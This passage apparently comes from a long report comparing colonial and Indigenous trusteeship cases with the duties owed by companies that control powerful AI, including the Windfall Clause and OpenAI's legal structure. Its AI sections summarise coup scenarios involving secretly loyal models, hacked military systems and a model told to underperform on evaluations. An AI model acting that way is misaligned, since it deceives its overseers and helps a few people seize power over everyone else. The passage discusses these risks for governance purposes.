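Under their agreement, three British Phosphate Commissioners owned the deposits and had to supply the three countries' farmers first, at close to cost price. The agreement put any surplus money from other sales in trust for the three governments, not the Nauruans. In *Keech*, the trustee could not keep a lease even though the child had no chance of getting it, but on Nauru the trustees bought the beneficiaries' main asset at a price they had set themselves. The arrangement continued after Nauru changed from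 a mandate to a UN trusteeship in 1947.

Mining left the land unusable. In 1965 the Nauruans' elected council told a UN visiting mission that the trustees should restore it. The mission replied that its members were not "experts in the matter" and made no recommendation. In 1966 the General Assembly urged the trustees to restore the island "irrespective of the cost involved", but it could not compel them, and they did not. Australia had also offered to move the Nauruans to an island off Queensland, but they refused because the move would have ended their existence as a separate people.

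During negotiations over the phosphate industry in 1967, the trustees asked whether the Nauruans would still press their claim after a financial settlement, and the Nauruans said they would. Their leader, Hammer DeRoburt, told the Trusteeship Council that his people accepted responsibility for land mined after 1 July 1967, when they began to receive the net proceeds, but not for land mined earlier. Nauru became independent on 31 January 1968. A year later, Australia wrote that the settlement had been generous enough to cover restoration.

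When Nauru sued in 1989, Australia argued that the United Nations had ended the trust without recording any breach, so Australia had no further responsibility. It also argued that Nauru had waited too long, and that the court could not judge one trustee without the other two. The court rejected these arguments in 1992. It found that everyone had known about the dispute when the trust ended, and that Nauru had never clearly given up its claim. The court dismissed only Nauru's claim to the commissioners' leftover assets, because Nauru had added it too late.

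The case was settled before the judges decided whether Australia had broken the trust. In August 1993 Australia agreed to pay 107 million Australian dollars, almost half of it over twenty years, but did not accept responsibility. Britain and New Zealand each contributed 12 million. In 1966 the Nauruans had cited an estimate of 91 million for restoring the land. Australian prices had risen roughly sevenfold since then, so the settlement was worth about a sixth of that estimate after inflation.

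Nauru got this far because it had become a state and because Australia had agreed in advance to let other states sue it. The Nauruans could hold Australia to account only after the trusteeship had ended, by which time most of the phosphate was gone.

### The Banabans and the higher trust

Ocean Island, which its people call Banaba, lies 160 miles east of Nauru. The same phosphate commissioners mined both islands, but Ocean Island belonged to a British colony and was never under a mandate. A colonial law of 1928 allowed compulsory purchase of land for mining and required royalties to be held "in trust" for the islanders. In 1931 the colony's resident commissioner, its local governor, used compulsory powers to lease 150 acres to the phosphate commissioners and set the royalty himself.

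Sir Bernard Braine, an MP who campaigned for the Banabans, said in Parliament that officials had told the islanders that paying them more than 11¾ old pence a ton would make their phosphate too expensive to sell (Hansard, 1979). According to Braine, the commissioners were then selling it to Australia for 150 pence a ton less than the nearest equivalent supply. If he was right, the buyers' discount was nearly thirteen times what the islanders received.

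The second deal was voluntary, at least in form. During the Second World War, Japanese forces occupied the island and deported most of its people. Afterwards Britain settled them on Rabi, an island in Fiji that it had bought with their royalties. In 1947, less than a year and a half after they arrived, the islanders signed away almost all their remaining phosphate. The British high commissioner had forbidden their official adviser to advise them.

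The Banabans brought two actions in London, and the hearings lasted more than a year (*Tito and Others v. Waddell and Others (No. 2)*, The Law Reports, 1977). They argued that the Crown was their fiduciary, that it therefore had a conflict of interest when its own official set the royalty in 1931, and that in 1947 it should have told them what the phosphate was worth or made sure they had independent advice.

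Sir Robert Megarry, the judge, rejected this in 1976. The Times (1976) reported his view that a formal document can use the word "trust" without creating anything a court will enforce. He relied on an old distinction between trusts "in the lower sense", which Chancery enforces, and trusts "in the higher sense", which are duties of government. Which kind a document creates depends on its wording as a whole, and he read the 1928 law as creating a duty of government. He also held that this duty belonged to the colony's government, not the United Kingdom's.

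In a passage that Braine read to Parliament, Megarry said nobody could call Britain's failures of 1947 "the proper discharge of the duties of trusteeship in the higher sense". He could identify a breach, and the victims were in court, but he had no remedy to give them.

The islanders' other action was over the mining company's 1913 promise to replant worked-out land with coconuts and other food-bearing trees wherever possible. Megarry held that the phosphate commissioners had inherited this promise and had to pay damages for breaking it. The Banabans therefore had a remedy under an ordinary contract with a company, but not under the Crown's trust.

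The claim they lost brought in more money, though, because the case had embarrassed the government. In May 1977 the foreign secretary, David Owen, offered the Banabans 10 million Australian dollars (about £6.25 million), while the commissioners later settled the replanting claim for £780,000. Owen insisted that his offer was not compensation and admitted no liability (Hansard 1977). He made it on condition that the Banabans did not appeal. A year later they had still not given up that right, so the government refused to pay. Braine said this sounded "suspiciously like blackmail" (Hansard 1978).

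### A golf club in Vancouver

The Musqueam are a First Nation whose reserve is in Vancouver. Canadian law did not let them lease the land themselves, so they had to surrender it to the Crown to lease on their behalf. In 1957 they surrendered 162 acres, over a third of their reserve, for a golf club. The Crown took the land "in trust to lease", in the words of the Federal Court of Canada's *Delbert Guerin v. The Queen* (1981).

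Officials had described the proposed terms to the Musqueam at a meeting, but then signed a much worse lease without consulting them again. The Musqueam did not get a copy until 1970. The lease ran for 75 years, though the club could end it after any fifteen-year period. The rent was $29,000 a year for the first fifteen years. For the next fifteen it could rise by no more than 15%, to $33,350, whatever happened to land prices in Vancouver.

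The trial judge found an express trust and awarded $10 million. The Crown won its appeal in the Federal Court of Appeal (*The Queen v. Delbert Guerin*, 1982). According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Guerin Case*, the appeal judge thought the Indian Act gave the government complete discretion over the land. In 1984 the Supreme Court of Canada restored the award. Its judges gave three sets of reasons, but all agreed that the Crown owed a duty that courts could enforce.

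Justice Dickson called the duty *sui generis* (one of a kind) but said that the Crown was still liable "as if such a trust were in effect". Johnston, then a law student in Saskatchewan, complained that Dickson had strained to avoid finding a trust and had left the duty's limits unclear. The criticism is reasonable, but the Musqueam received their money even though Dickson did not call the duty a trust.

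Dickson reasoned that Megarry's higher trust did not cover this case because the Musqueam's interest in their land was older than any statute, so the Crown was not just handing out a public benefit. This does not fully separate the two cases, since the Banabans had also owned their island before the British came. A better distinction is that Canada had made itself the only party through which the Musqueam could lease their land, and had accepted the land for an agreed purpose, whereas the Banabans' claim depended on a royalty set under a statute and on a contract they had signed themselves. Even so, in 1947 the Banabans depended on British officials at least as heavily as the Musqueam did on Canadian ones, and a more sympathetic judge might have decided their case the other way.

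### What the United States has accepted

In 1831 Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that the relation of Native nations to the United States resembled "that of a ward to his guardian". From 1887 the government divided much of their land among individual owners. It held the land in trust, leased it for grazing, oil and timber, and was supposed to pay the income into the owners' accounts.

Elouise Cobell, a banker and member of the Blackfeet Nation in Montana, sued in 1996 because nobody could tell the owners how much money they should have, although a 1994 statute required the government to account for it. The trial court held two interior secretaries in contempt, but an appeals court overturned one of those rulings. In 2008 a judge concluded that a full accounting was impossible with the money Congress was willing to spend. The government settled the next year for $3.4 billion. Only about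 $1.5 billion went to account holders, and most of the rest was for buying up small shares in the divided land. The owners could prove from the missing records that the trustee had failed, but without those records they could not prove how much they had lost.

The Supreme Court has been stricter with claims that rest on the general trust relationship. In 1985 an Interior Department official was about to approve a royalty of 20% on Navajo coal. The coal company's lobbyist met privately with the interior secretary, who then told the official to delay the decision. The Navajo did not know the reason for the delay and needed the income, so they settled for 12.5%. In 2003 the Court held that no statute gave them a claim for damages. On the same day it ruled for the White Mountain Apache, whose old fort the government had allowed to decay. The difference was that, under a statute, the government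 held the fort in trust for the tribe and was allowed to use the buildings.

In 2011 the US Supreme Court refused to let the Jicarilla Apache see the legal advice that the government had received about managing the tribe's funds. An ordinary trustee usually has to show such advice to the beneficiary, since he obtained it to run the trust. The Court thought the government had taken the advice as a sovereign and not as a private trustee.

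The Navajo lost again at the US Supreme Court in *Arizona et al. v. Navajo Nation et al* (2023). An 1868 treaty gave them a reservation and, by implication, the right to use the water the reservation needed. They asked the government to assess how much water they needed and plan how to secure it. Five justices held that the treaty imposed no such duty, because the government owes enforceable duties to a tribe "only to the extent it expressly accepts those responsibilities". The four dissenters thought the Navajo were asking only that the government identify the water rights it already held for them.

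| Claim | What the claimants relied on | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banaban royalties | A law saying "in trust" | Lost |
| Banaban replanting | A contract to plant trees | Won damages |
| Musqueam lease | Land surrendered for an agreed purpose | Won $10 million |
| Navajo coal | General duties over mining leases | Lost |
| Apache fort | A statute on one property the government used | Won the right to damages |
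| Navajo water | A treaty that did not mention securing water | Lost |

In this table, the word "trust" appears in both successful and unsuccessful claims. The claimants who won could identify a particular asset that the other party had taken charge of and a specific duty it had to carry out with that asset. When the duty was a general one to look after people, judges left it to politicians.

The Musqueam case does not fit the American rule well, because officials had only described the lease terms aloud. Canadian judges inferred the duty from the Crown's control over the land and the way it had acquired that control. The American Court says liability "cannot be premised on control alone", which almost directly rejects, for the federal government, the idea that power over people makes its holder their fiduciary. Canadian law comes closer to accepting that idea, but in *Wewaykum Indian Band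 v. Canada* (2002) the Supreme Court of Canada still tied the duty to specific interests and held that it is narrower before a reserve exists than after.

### Wards who disagree

Many critics of empire think that calling foreign rule a trust made it worse. A conqueror who relies on force leaves the conquered free to say he has no right to be there, but a trustee claims to rule for their benefit and says they are not yet fit to judge whether he does. He can then treat any protest as more proof that they are not ready. Article 22 assumed this unfitness and let the trustees decide when it had ended.

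The paternalistic attitude lasted longer than the system. In 1977 Owen wanted to put the Banabans' 10 million dollars into a fund so that it would not be "squandered", and another MP warned him against "smug paternalism". The Banabans' leaders wanted to control the money themselves, and they had some reason to doubt the government's judgement about their finances.

Defenders of trusteeship can reply that this was bad trusteeship. In English private law, adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to the whole of a trust can end it and take the property, even if the trustee thinks them foolish. A proper trustee for capable people would therefore have to consult them and prepare for the trust to end. The UN Charter moved toward this by making self-government or independence a goal of trusteeship, according to the people's "freely expressed wishes". Canadian courts have moved the same way.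 Salomons and Hanson's *Guerin Case* treats the Crown's failure to consult the Musqueam about the revised lease as evidence that it had not acted in their interest. The Centre for First Nations Governance's *Blueberry River Indian Band v. Canada* explains that the Crown, in carrying out its duty, has to respect a band's authority to make its own decisions.

The reply is sound as far as it goes, but anyone who makes it has to accept most of the objection. If the people can end the arrangement whenever they like, the trustee is close to being an adviser or an agent. If they cannot, someone else is still deciding whether they are fit to rule themselves. In 1960 the General Assembly declared that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation should never be a pretext for delaying independence. In doing so, it rejected the assumption behind the sacred trust. Self-government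 did not guarantee good management, and Nauru's own leaders later lost most of its phosphate fund through bad investments. But such failures do not justify putting an independent people back under a trustee.

People not yet born, by contrast, really cannot speak for themselves, so it is no insult to say so. But nobody can consult them, and whoever claims to speak for them gains power over the living.

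### What carries over to AI holders

The most useful lesson comes from the 1947 negotiations, in which the Banabans' adviser answered to the other side. A small country would be in much the same position if it were deciding whether to let an AI company run its tax system and its finance ministry used that company's model to judge whether the price was fair. If the company owes the country anything like a trustee's duty, it should at least disclose what the contract is worth to it and encourage the ministry to pay for independent advice.

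Supervision also failed for reasons that have little to do with empire. The 1965 mission to Nauru lacked the expertise to judge a mining problem, and a committee of diplomats would have the same trouble with an AI model. Half the members of the Trusteeship Council were trustees themselves, and the Council had no power to order a trustee to stop. Cobell's case shows that a supervisor also needs records made at the time. If an AI holder deletes the logs of what its system did, a court may be sure that someone was harmed but unable to determine who, or how much.

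The objection about domination applies to only some of those who control AI. A company that refuses to tell people how to make a pathogen is protecting third parties, without judging whether its users can run their own lives. But if a company decides which political arguments a population is ready to hear, it is making the assumption in Article 22 that some people cannot yet run their own lives.

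Other parts of this history depended on conditions specific to empire. The peoples who won in court had land, leaders and often treaties that were older than the trustee's power, so judges could tell who they were and what they had lost. Humanity has no treaty with an AI company and has not surrendered land to one, so its claim against those who control powerful AI is weaker than the Musqueam's.

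But in one respect, the claim against a company is easier. Megarry's higher trust was a doctrine about governments, and the American Court limits the federal duty out of respect for Congress and the president. Nauru needed Australia's consent before any international court could hear its case. A private company has none of these protections in an ordinary court. It can still argue that its promises to humanity were only statements of purpose, much as the 1928 law turned out to be, so the exact wording of those promises matters a lot.

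## What would a trustee's duties require of someone who controls powerful AI?

Suppose that someone who controls powerful AI is a trustee for humanity, including people not yet born. Writers on AI have tried to say what such a person would owe, though they rarely used the word "trustee". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) only "for the benefit of all humanity" and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

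Supporters of the principle wanted people to agree to it early. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, that this meant saying in advance that advanced AI "is not a private good" (*Shared Benefit Principle*, 2018). He said most people could still comfortably accept the idea because nobody knew which company or country would develop advanced AI first. Whoever ended up with that power might be less willing to accept it.

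The institute put a version of this principle in the Asilomar principles, which many AI researchers signed in 2017, and OpenAI uses similar language about itself. But as a duty, the principle is as vague as the bishop's "benevolence and liberality". A trustee's ordinary duties are more useful because each addresses a particular way that trustees go wrong.

### Loyalty and political power

The worst thing a disloyal controller of powerful AI could do is use it to take or keep political power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how this might happen. It assumes AI systems much more capable than those that existed when it was published, able to surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

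Even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials, and some of them may refuse his orders. Forethought's main worry is that AI could remove this check by letting a leader replace these people with AI systems that openly obey him alone. This might happen without a deliberate plot. In one Forethought scenario, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots that follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which the robots should obey when the two conflict.

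The head of an AI company might replace his engineers with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation could then pass that loyalty to the next, and later generations could end up running an army's drones. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, though Forethought conceded that this deception was basic and easy to discover.

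A small group might also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to hack the army's machines, build weapons in secret, or plan a takeover by ordinary political methods such as propaganda and selective prosecution. The group would not need to control the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else intervened. Afterwards the new ruler could replace even his allies with AI systems and perhaps stay in power indefinitely.

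An executive would breach the duty of loyalty if he sold the army a system that he had secretly trained to put his own orders above the law. As in *Keech*, the beneficiaries would not have to prove harm. The breach would be complete when he handed over the system, even if he never gave it an order. Researchers sometimes train a hidden aim into a test model to see whether auditors can find it, but they do not supply that model to an army for use.

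Loyalty gives much less guidance in a constitutional crisis. Suppose a president and a legislature each claim lawful command of the army, and the courts have not yet ruled. The company that supplies the army's AI has to decide whose orders the system will follow. Switching the system off may let whichever side has more human soldiers win. Every option affects who governs, and the company can't decide by asking what benefits humanity, because both sides will claim to be acting for humanity's benefit.

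Lobbying is a more ordinary problem. A company might use an unreleased model to plan its campaign against a bill that would regulate the company, giving it better strategic advice than any legislator could get. Lobbying is legal, and Forethought admits that some misuse of AI on the way to a coup would look much like it. Forethought recommends sharing such abilities widely, including with legislatures, which would reduce the company's advantage without anyone having to decide when persuasion becomes a seizure of power.

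### Conflicts of interest

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) applies a trustee-like ban on conflicts of interest to AI companies' dealings with their users. He argues that when a company designs an assistant to seem attentive and concerned, and people come to rely on it, the company has in effect undertaken to act for them. If it also trains the assistant to keep them chatting because that brings in money, it has a conflict whenever more chatting is bad for them. Lange thinks the conflict is itself a breach of duty, even if no one is harmed.

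A company in this position must eliminate the conflict if it can. If it can't, it must keep the conflict from shaping its decisions, for example by separating the staff who work to increase engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour, and by letting independent reviewers examine the training. If neither approach works, the company must stop the conflicted activity. Lange suspects that neutralising the conflict will be difficult, because the metric that makes the company money is often closely tied to the one it trains the system to increase.

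Lange describes duties to users and leaves conflicts between users for later work, but the same three steps make sense for a trustee of humanity. Suppose an executive will receive a large bonus if a model launches by June, and in May he overrules the safety team's advice to wait. That is a plain breach, and the company could easily have avoided it by giving the decision to someone without such a bonus. A harder problem is that nearly everyone at the company may own shares in it. The company would then need outside reviewers who can delay a launch, and it should not launch if it refuses to accept any.

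Rivalry between companies makes the conflict rule harder to apply. A company may say it has to launch now because a less careful competitor will otherwise take the lead. Staying ahead is in the company's own interest, but it might also be in humanity's interest if the competitor really is less careful. The rule can't settle whether the company is right, but it does give a good reason not to let the company be the only judge.

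### Profit and the Windfall Clause

Some gains would breach the rule against unauthorised profit on any reading. If a company's unreleased model predicts a failed wheat harvest, and an executive buys wheat before telling anyone, he has enriched himself with a power he holds for others. He would have to hand over the gain even if his purchases did not raise the price of bread.

It is unclear whether a company that controls powerful AI could keep its ordinary profit from subscriptions. Applied literally, the rule against trustees profiting from their position would forbid all of it, since humanity cannot consent and there is no settlor to authorise it. Few investors would then pay for the chips that AI requires. The trusteeship would therefore need a term setting how much profit the company may keep.

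Bostrom had suggested in *Superintelligence* that a company could keep its profits up to some very high ceiling and share the rest with humanity. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, turned this into a detailed proposal, and GovAI's *The Windfall Clause* set it out at greater length in 2020. An AI company would promise now to give away part of any future profits so large that only an economic transformation could produce them. The share would rise in bands, like an income tax:

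| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this band that the company gives away |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion (about $24 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is about $488 billion, just under a tenth of the profit.

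Directors could probably make a promise this large without betraying the company's shareholders, because American courts generally judge directors by what they could know when they decided, and a company that signs early is unlikely ever to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that if the company has a 1% chance of earning such profits, and would then owe the same sum every year forever, the expected cost today is about $649 million. That is roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

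The proposal also has a moral basis that does not depend on who built the system. According to *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a forum summary of a later paper by Bostrom and two colleagues, if you force someone to take a risk, it is fair to give them a share of any reward. The farmer with no account at the company bears some of the risk from its system, so he should get a share of any money it makes.

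One objection is that governments should tax these profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but persuading a few companies is easier than persuading a political majority, and a company can send money abroad more readily than most tax systems do. They are also right to worry about evasion. A company about to make a windfall could keep hundreds of billions of dollars by finding a loophole, such as licensing its best model to a firm that had not signed the agreement.

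Even so, the clause would make the profit rule specific enough that a breach could be proved. If the company in the example gave away $100 billion, an accountant could show that it was $388 billion short. But the clause covers only money, so a company could pay everything it owed and still use its system to keep a friendly government in office.

It is not clear that any AI company has signed such a clause. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute described a successor, the Windfall Trust, which hoped to create a fund that would give everyone on Earth a share. The institute noted that even the most profitable company was then several hundred billion dollars short of earning 1% of world output. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* now calls the Windfall Trust a "policy accelerator" that helps governments prepare for AI's economic effects, and the trust's *Introducing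 the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a collection of policies to choose from. The organisation still wants to share the gains widely, but its recent work addresses governments more than companies. Companies have also made their own pledges. Nolan (2025) reported that the OpenAI foundation pledged $25 billion for health and for coping with AI's disruptions, but a fixed sum does not grow with profits.

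### Prudence when nobody knows the risk

A prudent trustee has to investigate possible harm. Lange argues that a company that could detect a pattern of harm but doesn't look for it has already breached its duty of care, even if its decisions turn out well. If the company says that looking would cost too much, it should show its figures to outsiders who have no commercial ties to it. He also notes that looking has an awkward side effect, because a company can only spot more harm by watching its users more closely.

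On this view, a company would plainly breach the duty if it released a model without running a good, week-long test of whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, when such a test existed. This would be a breach even if the model turned out to be harmless.

Suppose a company runs every available test on a new AI system and experts still disagree about the risk, with one putting the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 20 and another at 1 in 100,000. A trustee buying shares can consult a century of prices and ask what other careful investors do, but there is no such record for a kind of system that nobody has released before. The trustee can also spread the fund over many companies so that one failure does little damage. The AI company can't limit the damage this way, because a catastrophe could harm all of humanity.

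Prudence still supports some precautions. The company could get an independent opinion, release the model to a few users first, and keep the ability to withdraw it. After that, careful people might disagree about whether to go ahead, and a court would struggle to call either choice careless.

### Giving account

An AI holder would plainly breach the duty to account if it learned that people had been harmed and then deleted the logs of what its system had done. It would also breach the duty by having the system do badly on purpose when outsiders evaluate it, so that they underestimate what it can do. Forethought warns that a leader could give this instruction to a secretly loyal model.

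The accounts of a family fund mostly list sums of money, but those of an AI holder would consist more of technical records. Forethought thinks auditors looking for a secret loyalty need to examine the model's internals and training data, and ideally also the training code and its change history. Lange adds that users should hear about important changes in advance, with reasons they can understand.

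A trustee must account to the beneficiaries, but when the beneficiary is humanity, it is less clear who should see the full account. A grandchild can ask to see the accounts of a family fund without causing harm, but humanity includes criminals. A company that has discovered how to trick its model into planning an attack on a power grid should not publish the trick. It could give the full account to auditors and legislators and a summary to everyone else, but it would then be tempted to classify anything embarrassing as dangerous. Someone outside the company would have to check what it withholds, and the duty to account does not determine who that should be.

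### Decisions that nobody can reverse

Trustees normally may not commit in advance to how they will use their discretion, because they are supposed to decide in light of the circumstances at the time. This doesn't amount to a general rule against irreversible acts, since a trustee who sells a house usually can't get it back. But the limit on advance commitments matters much more when the thing held in trust is power. If a company gave a ruling family sole, permanent and irrevocable control of the system that runs a country's police, it would have made the decision for every later trustee and citizen.

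Publishing a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, is just as permanent but much harder to judge. Someone who downloads them may be planning a massacre, but publication also makes it harder for a small group to keep the best AI to itself, one of Forethought's main fears.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. A company that waits a year at least leaves next year's board free to choose again, which is a good reason for caution when the danger is a permanent loss of freedom. But anyone who dies during that year has permanently lost any chance of being cured.

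### An invented release

In an invented example with unrealistically precise numbers, a company has a model that would spare 10 million living people a grave harm, such as going blind. Releasing it would also add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a permanent autocracy by helping a small group seize power. In this example, living under the autocracy would be about as bad for each person as going blind, and nothing else matters.

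Counting future generations can change whether release looks right. Suppose release would spare 10 million people but carry a 0.1% chance of a permanent autocracy that harms all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of living people harmed is 8 million, so release looks right if only they count. But a permanent autocracy would also harm people born later. If ten more generations of 8 billion people follow, the total is 88 billion people and the expected number harmed is 88 million, which is more than the 10 million spared.

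| Who counts | People spared | Expected number harmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The living | 10 million | 8 million |
| The living and one later generation | 10 million | 16 million |
| The living and ten later generations | 10 million | 88 million |

Counting a single later generation reverses the answer. If only the living count, release is right as long as the added risk is below 0.125%. If ten later generations also count, the limit falls to about 0.011%. The result also depends on a probability that nobody could measure, and no expert could tell those two risks apart.

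The choice of whom to count also matters in real arguments. In his paper on timing, Bostrom considers only people who already exist. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everybody at once, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below one in three.

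Bostrom compares launching powerful AI to a patient accepting dangerous surgery because the disease will kill him anyway. He does not recommend a reckless launch, and many versions of his model favour a short pause once the system is ready. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The comparison also leaves out consent, which a trustee could not ignore. A patient chooses his own operation, but most of humanity would have no say in the launch.

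Bostrom leaves later generations for future work and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It is reasonable to study one part of the question this way, but a trustee who relied on his analysis alone would breach the duty of impartiality by leaving out later generations, who are also beneficiaries.

Trust law would require him to give each class of beneficiaries due regard, not to add up everyone's interests. An English pension case, *Edge v Pensions Ombudsman* (1999), shows how much freedom this leaves. The trustees had used a surplus to improve the terms for current employees and gave nothing extra to people who had already retired. The ombudsman found this unfair, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that trustees may prefer one group as long as they use their power for its proper purpose and properly consider what is relevant.

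On that approach, the company's board would breach its duty if it never discussed anyone who will be alive in 2150. If it studied the risk of autocracy seriously, took advice and recorded its reasons, it could probably release the model or withhold it without breaching the duty of impartiality. A court might step in if no reasonable trustee could make the decision, such as accepting a 50% chance of permanent autocracy to cure a minor skin condition, but it would be unlikely to do so if the chance were 0.1%. The objection about conflicting interests therefore also applies to conflicts between generations.

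### Why money is easier to share than power

A trustee who holds only money can sometimes express impartiality as a number. Norway saves its oil income in a fund that in 2024 was worth nearly five times the yearly output of its mainland economy. According to the IMF, the government tries to be fair between generations by spending around 3% of the fund's value each year, the return it expects above inflation over the long run. One budget proposal assumed a fund of 18,500 billion kroner, so the guideline would allow about 555 billion. The same policy protected the grandchildren in the example of the grandmother's fund.

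The 3% is an estimate. The Norwegian government's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026* shows that officials expected a return of 4% in 2001 and cut this to 3% from the 2018 budget. On a fund of 18,500 billion kroner, that one percentage point moves 185 billion kroner a year from present spending to the future. The guideline also allows the government to spend more for a while after a shock, provided it spends less in good and normal times. In the Norwegian government's *The Revised National Budget*, the figure for 2026 is 2.7%.

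Limiting spending to the Norwegian fund's expected return does not guarantee a fair division between generations. It preserves the fund's total value, so each person's share shrinks if the population grows. Later Norwegians may also be richer, which would be a reason to spend more now. But anyone can see whether the government spent 3% or 6%, and a later government can make up for overspending by saving more.

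None of this works for power over other people. Such power can't be measured in units, and it has no yearly return that the living could spend while leaving the rest intact. A government that overspends in a recession can repay the fund later, but nobody can give people back the decades they spent under a dictatorship. If the dictatorship were permanent, there would be no later time to try to make amends.

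A rule can still limit how much power one person holds. Forethought recommends that no single person control enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and that armies develop such systems with AI from several independent suppliers. An inspector could count the suppliers. She would find it harder to judge how many armed drones are enough for a coup, but she could still object if one general controlled all of them. Such limits reduce the chance of a disaster, but they don't determine how much of that chance the living may accept in return for a cure.

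### Which duties are specific enough?

An outsider could most easily judge a breach when a duty forbids a specific act, such as secretly training a system to obey one person or deleting its logs. The rule against conflicts of interest is also fairly specific, because people can find out who made a decision and what that person stood to gain. The duty not to hand over permanent control is similar, although reasonable people would still disagree about whether publishing a model's weights breaches it.

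Private dealing would breach the profit rule as it stands, but no one could measure the company's ordinary earnings against that rule until someone adopted a formula like the Windfall Clause. An outsider could check whether the board followed the procedures for prudence and impartiality, but very little else. In the hypothetical case, the board could run every test, discuss the people of 2150 honestly and at length, and still release the model, and it would probably have fulfilled both duties.

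## What have AI companies legally promised humanity?

A company can take on duties that the general law does not impose, either by signing a contract or by writing them into its founding documents. OpenAI and Anthropic both claim to work for humanity's benefit. Each has made part of that claim legally binding, but much of the rest is in non-binding statements.

### A certificate and a charter

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation in Delaware, legally created by a certificate of incorporation that also set its basic rules. According to Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, the certificate made the nonprofit's property "irrevocably dedicated" to safe AI research and barred any private person from taking a share of its income. These terms are legally binding, so if a director moved the nonprofit's money into his own account, an attorney general could go to court,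 as with any charity.

But the certificate restricts only what the nonprofit does with its own property. It does not stop the nonprofit from holding shares in a business that makes other people rich, and OpenAI later set up such a business.

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles on a website. It is not a certificate of incorporation, which American lawyers often call a charter. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, wrote most of it, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The Charter includes the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and a commitment to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power".

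Latsonas doubts that a duty this broad could bind anyone. The Banabans lost their royalty claim even though the statute behind it used the word "trust". OpenAI's charter is not a statute, and nobody outside the company gave anything in return for it.

The charter also makes a more specific promise, that OpenAI will stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Outsiders could at least notice whether OpenAI had stopped competing. But OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and how close the rival is to AGI, so it could always find a reason to keep competing.

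### From capped profits to ordinary shares

By 2019 OpenAI needed billions of dollars that donors would not give, so it created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. This partly served the purpose of the Windfall Clause, because the nonprofit's share would have been largest if the company made extraordinary profits.

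The nonprofit's directors had no duty to raise profits for investors, and in November 2023 they used their power to fire Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He returned five days later. TIME reports that Microsoft, other investors and staff who owned valuable equity had pressured the board. Most of the directors who had fired him then left the board. The directors had the legal right to fire him, but the company could hardly run without the people who objected.

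In October 2025 OpenAI removed the caps. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, in which all shareholders hold ordinary stock. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held a 26% stake worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and staff and other investors held 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

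If the company's value rose a hundredfold, to $50 trillion, without new shares being issued, the Foundation's 26% would be worth $13 trillion, excluding its warrant, and the other owners would hold $37 trillion. Under the original caps, a large part of that $37 trillion could have gone to the nonprofit. OpenAI can fairly reply that investors might never have paid for the necessary computers on the old terms, and that a quarter of a hugely valuable company is worth more to the nonprofit than full ownership of a failed one. Still, the caps were the closest thing OpenAI had to a formula for sharing its profits with humanity, though humanity was not a party to the contracts that contained them.

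### What Delaware asks of directors

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation. If a company's AI system disrupted a farmer's market, the farmer would probably count as materially affected, even if he had never bought anything from the company.

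But under section 365, these rules give directors no duty "to any person" because of that person's interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct. The directors must weigh the farmer's interests, but they do not owe him that duty. A director meets the balancing requirement if her decision is informed, disinterested, and not so bad that nobody of sound judgement would approve it.

Suppose delaying an AI model's release by three months would cost stockholders $3 billion but let engineers fix a flaw that might help someone make a pathogen. A trustee for humanity could not weigh the stockholders' loss against the danger, because she would not be working for the stockholders. The director of a public benefit corporation has to take that loss into account. If she studies both sides and has no personal stake in the decision, the law will probably let her either delay the release or go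 ahead.

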